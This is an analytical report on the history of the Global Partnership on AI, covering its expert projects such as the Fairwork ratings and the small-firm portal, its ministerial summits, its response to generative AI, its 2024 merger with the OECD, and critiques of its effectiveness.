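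Cant and colleagues emphasize appeals because they distrust the usual safeguard, a human who supervises the machine's decisions. They cite research showing that supervisors often lack the time and knowledge to catch errors, and that explanations can make them trust a system too much. The person affected by a decision has a much stronger reason to look for mistakes, and courts rely on defendants to appeal for the same reason. Warehouse workers who expect to lose their jobs if they complain may not appeal, so the right of appeal probably depends on the principle about unions.

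Fairwork revised the ten principles instead of scoring companies against them as written. It studied two workplaces, Amazon in Britain and Sama, a company that labels data for AI developers in Kenya and Uganda. Workers and other participants kept returning to more basic problems. *AI for Fair Work* (2025) explains that the revised principles therefore concentrate on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Fairwork awards a company up to ten points based on desk research and interviews with managers and workers, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fairwork AI report improving employment conditions for invisible internet workers*.

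Sama, for example, invited Fairwork to assess it and at first received no points. According to Fairwork's (2025) follow-up report, Sama then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes to its policies and practices, and its score for 2023 rose to five. Some of the increase may reflect better documentation, since the new evidence and the new policies arrived together. Two years later Fairwork recorded another 22 changes or new commitments, but Sama's score fell to three. It earned one point each for pay, conditions and contracts, and none for management or representation, according to the Fairwork (2025) summary.

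Sama's score fell despite 22 more changes. The 2025 points depended on confirmed evidence of current policy and practice, so perhaps Sama no longer kept some of the promises it made in 2023, or could no longer prove that it did. Fairwork wrote the principles, awarded the points and reported the changes, which would normally be a reason to discount a success story, but its account is more credible because it also published the lower score.

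The ratings also cover workers who help to make AI, such as Sama's staff, whereas the 2022 report was mainly about workers managed by AI, like the warehouse workers in the example. Fairwork (2025) later assessed Humans in the Loop, another data-labelling company, again as part of its work with GPAI. The Amazon study is closer to the original subject, but Fairwork presents it as a case study rather than a rating. Fairwork now offers audits and certification to companies, so this part of the project has continued after the Experts Group ended.

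### Interviews in 140 workplaces

The future of work group also collected examples of AI in ordinary workplaces for what it called an observation platform. Over three years, experts and students gathered 140 cases from more than 15 countries by interviewing people about how their organisations used AI. The questionnaire had sections on training and bias. Experts mentored the students, whom the group called "junior investigators". The group planned to put the cases on a website where companies could learn from each other.

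Interviews like these can uncover problems that nobody had thought to put in a survey, but they cannot show how common those problems are. The group did not draw the 140 cases at random, and a company that is proud of its AI is more likely to agree to an interview with a student than one that has just abandoned a system or is in a dispute with its staff about it. A single interview also cannot separate the effect of the software from that of a new manager or a pay rise that came at the same time. To do that, the group would have needed to visit the same workplaces before and after they adopted AI, and compare them with similar workplaces that had not adopted it.

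GPAI said that using its own experts to gather cases ensured "neutrality and trustworthiness". Using experts may have made the interviewers more careful, but it did not affect which companies agreed to talk. Fairwork, by contrast, looked at very few employers, but it asked for evidence and checked what managers said against what workers said.

### A portal for small firms, and licences for data

The innovation and commercialization group spent its first years on small and medium-sized firms, which often lack the staff, data and money to adopt AI. Its main product was a web portal that introduces these firms to AI and matches them with suppliers. AI Singapore provided technical support for building the portal.

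Firms can use the portal to read success stories, search for uses of AI in their own line of business, and rate their "AI maturity" as unaware, aware, ready or competent. A separate index assesses suppliers on subjects that include ethics and governance, and the portal is supposed to list only those that are mature enough. This is a sensible way to protect small firms that cannot judge a software company themselves, provided that the index identifies good suppliers. In 2022 the group still wanted to find out whether its indices served their purpose and how companies used them.

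France, Germany, Poland and Singapore tested the portal, according to GPAI, and other members could adapt it for their own firms. GPAI's account does not cover how many firms found a supplier through the portal, or whether any of them went on to use AI successfully. A field test in four countries is more than most of the group's projects achieved, but it does not amount to adoption, and the only evidence of the test is the experts' own report. The group also began a version for farming, with a first release planned for December 2023.

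Its intellectual property project started with a short guide for young companies and moved on to a harder problem, the lack of widely used standard contracts for sharing data and trained models. Programmers can publish software under a familiar open source licence, and photographers can use Creative Commons, so people who receive their work know roughly what they may do with it without hiring a lawyer.

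Data raises questions that those licences were not written to cover. If a hospital lets a start-up use its scans, for example, the contract has to specify whether the start-up may train a commercial model on them, who owns that model and whether the start-up can pass it on after the agreement ends. If the start-up gets scans from ten hospitals under different contracts, the strictest contract may determine what it can do with the finished model. Standard terms would make it much easier to combine data from several hospitals, but hospitals with different privacy laws and ambitions might never agree on them.

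The group interviewed people who worked on open data and model licences, and in 2023 it held workshops with the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich and Duke University in the United States. In that year's annual report, GPAI singled out the workshops as a success and said they were meant to help others develop standard terms. This was a more modest aim than writing a licence, but a licence is useful only if many people adopt it, and lawyers and companies are more likely to adopt one they helped to write.

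## Advice to governments at the annual summits, and the merger with the OECD

Governments took little part in writing what the experts produced for them. They chose the themes, approved the work plan and met the experts at an annual summit, where ministers could choose whether to act on the results.

### Montreal and Paris

Montreal hosted the first summit online on 3 and 4 December 2020. More than 200 experts attended, along with 14 participants of ministerial rank from nine countries, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2020). At least five of the fourteen founding countries therefore sent nobody of that rank. The experts presented five reports, one from each working group and one from the pandemic subgroup. These mostly surveyed existing initiatives and proposed projects for 2021, which left ministers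 with little to decide. *Why This Matters* (Shields, 2020), the opening speech, called for "tangible action" but proposed hardly any specific measures. Its most specific plea was for AI in drug discovery, the field of BenevolentAI, which Shields ran.

Politicians were more encouraging in Paris in November 2021. Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, urged the other members to use the experts' proposals, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021). Macron told the experts, "We, heads of State and Governments, are counting on you", and said that governments would then decide on collective rules. Listeners could reasonably conclude that the experts were there to advise on rules, which some other governments were determined to prevent.

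The experts' most concrete proposal that autumn was a roadmap for using AI against climate change. They had taken a preliminary version to COP26, the UN climate conference, and the working group was to adopt it in Paris, according to the OECD's *A responsible AI strategy for climate action*. Britain's business department then worked with them on the roadmap's first recommendation, a shared collection of data for developers of climate-related AI. This is the best early example of a government taking up the experts' advice, although the account comes from the experts themselves.

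### Twelve recommendations in Tokyo

In 2022 the experts wrote their first joint annual report, which made twelve recommendations to governments. Ten of the twelve asked governments only to "consider" something, so a government could have complied with most of the list just by discussing it. One of these ten, a single sentence long, suggested "either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines", without saying which was better.

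The experts proposed prize contests for responsible AI, costing from 250,000 to several million (they gave no currency), with projects that could make a difference within 15 to 20 months. They also wanted long-term investment in organisations that look after data on behalf of others, and wanted employers to consult workers about AI systems.

The same report also warned that foundation models were opaque and hard to control, and that criminals could use them for fraud and misinformation. The warning was timely, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, just after ministers met in Tokyo on 21 and 22 November. But it appeared in a list of subjects for the experts to explore, and none of the twelve recommendations dealt with it.

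The experts cared most about their recommendation that each government consider adopting a project, either by joining its steering group or by supporting its wider use. GPAI acknowledged in its report that the connection between experts and governments needed to be "reviewed and strengthened". In their declaration, published by GPAI (2022), ministers welcomed the report and said they "take note of the recommendations", diplomatic wording that did not commit them to any action. They did encourage members to work closely with the experts.

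Two governments were already doing so. Britain's Office for AI had collaborated on data trusts and data justice, and Singapore's media and technology regulator on privacy-enhancing technologies. Governments that responded to the request itself are harder to find. A year later, ministers promised to adopt relevant projects "in line with country-specific contexts and priorities" but named none they had adopted. The experts were still advertising new projects as "open for immediate adoption" because the basic project budget, which came from Canada and France, did not cover them. The clearest later case is Britain's request for a review of its template for describing public algorithms, made after the Experts Group had ceased to exist.

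### The rush to generative AI

The release of ChatGPT made the yearly planning cycle seem slow. American officials asked Martinez, the new chair, for what she called "a quick analysis" of how generative AI would make existing problems worse. In January 2023 she met with the working groups' co-chairs and the support centres and proposed a "Town Hall" where experts and governments could talk without the usual hierarchy. It took place on 15 May.

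The experts mainly suggested giving scientists and other developers access to the resources they needed to build AI, as a counterweight to the companies. Governments wanted to know which risks existing law missed, who would be liable for harm, what happened to copyright, and how people could distinguish AI output from human work. The account in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023) contains far more of these questions than answers, so it is more a record of concerns than the analysis the US had requested.

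Four days after the Town Hall, G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and started a process on advanced AI, to which GPAI was to contribute practical projects. The annual report presents this as a consequence of the Town Hall, but a simpler explanation is that Japan chaired both the G7 and GPAI's Council that year. Martinez described the G7's request in grander terms than the rest of the report, as a call for "specific advisory and strategic solutions". At a UN internet conference in Kyoto in October, GPAI presented the experts' response to the G7's concerns. Martinez counted 18 "solutions" to ten concerns, all still in the "pipeline", and acknowledged that ongoing projects already addressed some of the concerns, so much of the response seems to have been existing work relabelled.

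The new part was Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), the first project to span all four working groups. It was meant to cover aspects of generative AI that the groups had missed and to answer governments' questions as they arose. This was a sensible remedy for the delay exposed at the Town Hall, but in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, SAFE was still awaiting the Council's approval.

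Experts and officials also met in Montreal on 25 and 26 September to design projects together. The workshop drew 80 participants from 18 countries, who proposed 44 initiatives and rated the event nine out of ten on average. The organisers had planned two tracks on advanced AI and one on climate change, but cancelled the climate track because too few people wanted to attend, although climate was one of the four priorities that governments had set for the experts. The 2024 plan still included a project called "Saving the Planet" among its five workshop projects, all of which needed a government to fund them. The others included coordinating access to computing power and, perhaps most usefully, auditing whether AI developers kept to their safety codes.

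Martinez's claim that the experts' work had entered "Executive Orders and AI directives" dates from this period. The work she most likely meant is the proposal on AI-content detection, but the only evidence that it influenced policy in the United States or Europe comes from the people who wrote it. The EU had not yet adopted its AI Act when she wrote. Ministers from the United States and the EU's other partners could have confirmed the claim at the New Delhi summit that December, but GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) does not mention executive orders or directives. It acknowledges a contribution to the G7 leaders' statement and, depending on how one reads a long sentence, to the declarations of the Bletchley AI safety summit and the G20. Without a named order or an official who confirms the link, the claim should carry very little weight.

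In New Delhi, ministers applauded the experts' contributions, which they had only welcomed in Tokyo. They also promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". By then, talks about who would host its secretariat had failed.

### How the merger happened

The OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year negotiating a replacement but could not agree on one. The merger plan that GPAI (2024) put to ministers does not explain why. Members extended the hosting arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and 18 governments formed a working group to find a permanent solution.

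On 7 March 2024 the working group offered the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. Officials chose the merger that day. The other option would have required finding a new host for the secretariat in less than four months, and this deadline probably influenced the choice. On 4 June the Executive Council accepted the plan, subject to clearer wording on the support centres, and on 26 June it approved the final text. Ministers then had two days to object in writing, with silence counting as consent. They announced the merger in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

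Governments and the secretariat drafted the plan, and officials approved it, without the experts' involvement. Under its transitional arrangements, the experts would be told that the new partnership existed.

The merger made the secretariat cheaper for members. Each had been contributing €54,000 a year, or about €1.6 million in total if all 29 had paid. Now the OECD's core budget would cover most of the cost, and members outside the OECD would pay €20,000. The support centres still relied on funding from their own governments, so the merger did much less to help fund the experts' projects.

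The new Council met in Belgrade on 4 December 2024, and the directors of the three support centres reported on the experts' activities (GPAI, 2025). One of them was Yuko Harayama, a former member of the future of work group who ran the Tokyo centre. The last project reports, including the guide to net zero, came out that month. In the Belgrade declaration, GPAI (2024) confirmed its own name "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", which suggests that calling the new body an "integrated partnership" for five months had confused people.

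### What the experts gave up

The new expert community combined the Experts Group with ONE AI, the OECD's own network, which had six groups on subjects such as AI incidents, computing and climate, and the future of AI. According to the OECD, ONE AI drew its members from nominations by OECD members, partner countries and recognised bodies for business, unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. The combined community mostly follows that model.

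| | Experts Group, 2022 rules | Expert community, 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ways in | Government nomination or self-nomination | Government nomination or invitation from the secretariat |
| Length of service | Renewable three-year terms | No limit |
| Role in steering | Six voting seats on the Steering Committee | Working group co-chairs sit on a Steering Group that takes no decisions |
| Role in the main governing body | No vote in the Executive Council | Co-chairs are observers in the Plenary, without a vote |
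| Control of reports | Experts responsible; governments could comment | Plenary must approve reports that carry the GPAI name |

The change to reports matters most, since governments previously could not block a finished text. The Plenary, where officials from every member country sit, decides by consensus, so a single government can keep the GPAI name off a report it dislikes. The secretariat also writes the main programme's reports, in consultation with the experts.

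Experts keep some independence because they can still publish without the Plenary's approval, under a related brand with its own logo. They must tell governments before publishing and give them three weeks to comment, and they must find funding outside the partnership's budget.

The experts' loss of their votes on the Steering Committee may have mattered less than it appears to, because the Executive Council could always reject a work plan that the committee had agreed. The experts also gained, because officials now have to read a finished report before they can approve it, whereas previously they could leave it unread. This could be worth some loss of control if the experts' main problem was that governments ignored them, though officials tend to remove interesting sentences when they have to agree on every one.

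In 2026 the community had more than 500 members, over three times as many as the old Experts Group, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Its working groups follow the partnership's programme of work, and the centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo remain active. The centres run innovation workshops, a laboratory for experimental projects, an incubator and an academy, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. The workshops and the academy date from the Experts Group's 2023 plans. Individual experts also stayed involved. Francesca Rossi of IBM, from the responsible AI group, chaired a meeting of the OECD's AI futures experts around the time of the first joint Plenary in November 2024, according to Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024).

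The partnership has added Malta and Saudi Arabia since the merger. Saudi Arabia is a surprising member, given that the United States had joined in the name of democratic values. The Council met again in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, with Singapore and Korea as co-chairs, according to GPAI (2026).

### Two explanations of what went wrong

Andrew Wyckoff wrote the fullest critique of GPAI, a Brookings article on the lessons of its merger with the OECD. He had directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation from July 2009 to July 2023 (Brookings, *Andrew W. Wyckoff*, 2023) and had overseen the creation of its working party on AI. He therefore had inside knowledge of the subject, but he was also judging a rival that his former employer had just absorbed.

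Wyckoff traces the partnership's problems first to Canada and France, which wanted an institution that they would lead. Their centres oversaw the substantive work, so other countries, and even the OECD, had no clear way to contribute. He also argues that the founders, to attract members, had suggested that contributions would be small or voluntary, and that the resulting uncertainty about funding led to frequent staff changes. He estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

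Wyckoff's most serious criticism is that GPAI's mandate was disputed. Experts joined to shape policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy belonged to officials at bodies such as the OECD and the European Commission. Brookings described the result as frustration and "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's experts produced a definition of AI, a classification scheme and a system for tracking incidents. Wyckoff considers GPAI's most demonstrable success to be diplomatic, since it grew from 15 members to 29.

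The experts agreed with some of this criticism. In 2022 they complained about their weak links with governments, and in 2023 they acknowledged that project funding still depended on Canada and France. But they disagreed about the outputs. Shields wrote that the projects had produced "useful, practical tools", and that governments now needed to trust the experts and put the research into practice.

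Each explanation favours the people who give it. Wyckoff is persuasive on money and control, where the experts' own reports support him, but "a dearth of useful outputs" is too sweeping. For example, Sama changed its employment policies after a Fairwork assessment, and Britain had its transparency template reviewed. His comparison with the OECD also omits an advantage its experts had: they worked alongside a committee of officials who could use definitions and classifications, while GPAI's experts often had to find a user after finishing their work. Wyckoff expects the merger to solve all three problems, but that seems optimistic for the centres, which still depend on three national governments.

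Assessments by people with no stake in either body are scarce. An article published by CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, concluded that neither GPAI nor the OECD was ready to govern AI globally. That is surely right, but GPAI's terms barred it from setting high-level norms, so the conclusion is a poor test of the experts' projects.

### UNESCO, the safety summits and the scientific panels

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, became an observer on GPAI's Council and Steering Committee in December 2020, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. UNESCO also nominated experts, including Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa and Teki Akuetteh Falconer of the Africa Digital Rights Hub, when GPAI had few African members that could do so.

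Relations with UNESCO later became more awkward. In their July 2024 declaration (GPAI, 2024), ministers reaffirmed their commitment to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Five months later in Belgrade, members could not agree on a proposal to mention the same document. The merger had brought in more governments, and each had to accept the text. The chair said that collaboration with UNESCO remained important.

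The AI safety summits competed more directly for ministers' attention. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, six weeks before GPAI's summit in New Delhi, and others followed in Seoul and Paris. In 2026 GPAI's Council met on the sidelines of the latest one, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which came much closer than GPAI ever had to the "IPCC of AI" that France once promoted. Yoshua Bengio, the responsible AI group's former co-chair, led it. According to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, 96 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The report assessed the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and made no policy recommendations.

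In 2023, GPAI still described its Experts Group as a body that "assesses the scientific, technical, and socio-economic information relevant to understanding advanced AI systems". This repeats the IPCC's mandate almost word for word, with AI in place of climate change. But the group's projects were mostly guides, tools and pilots, and it never produced a regular assessment of what was known about AI and how certain that knowledge was. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly gave that task to a new scientific panel of 40 experts, which is to report every year.
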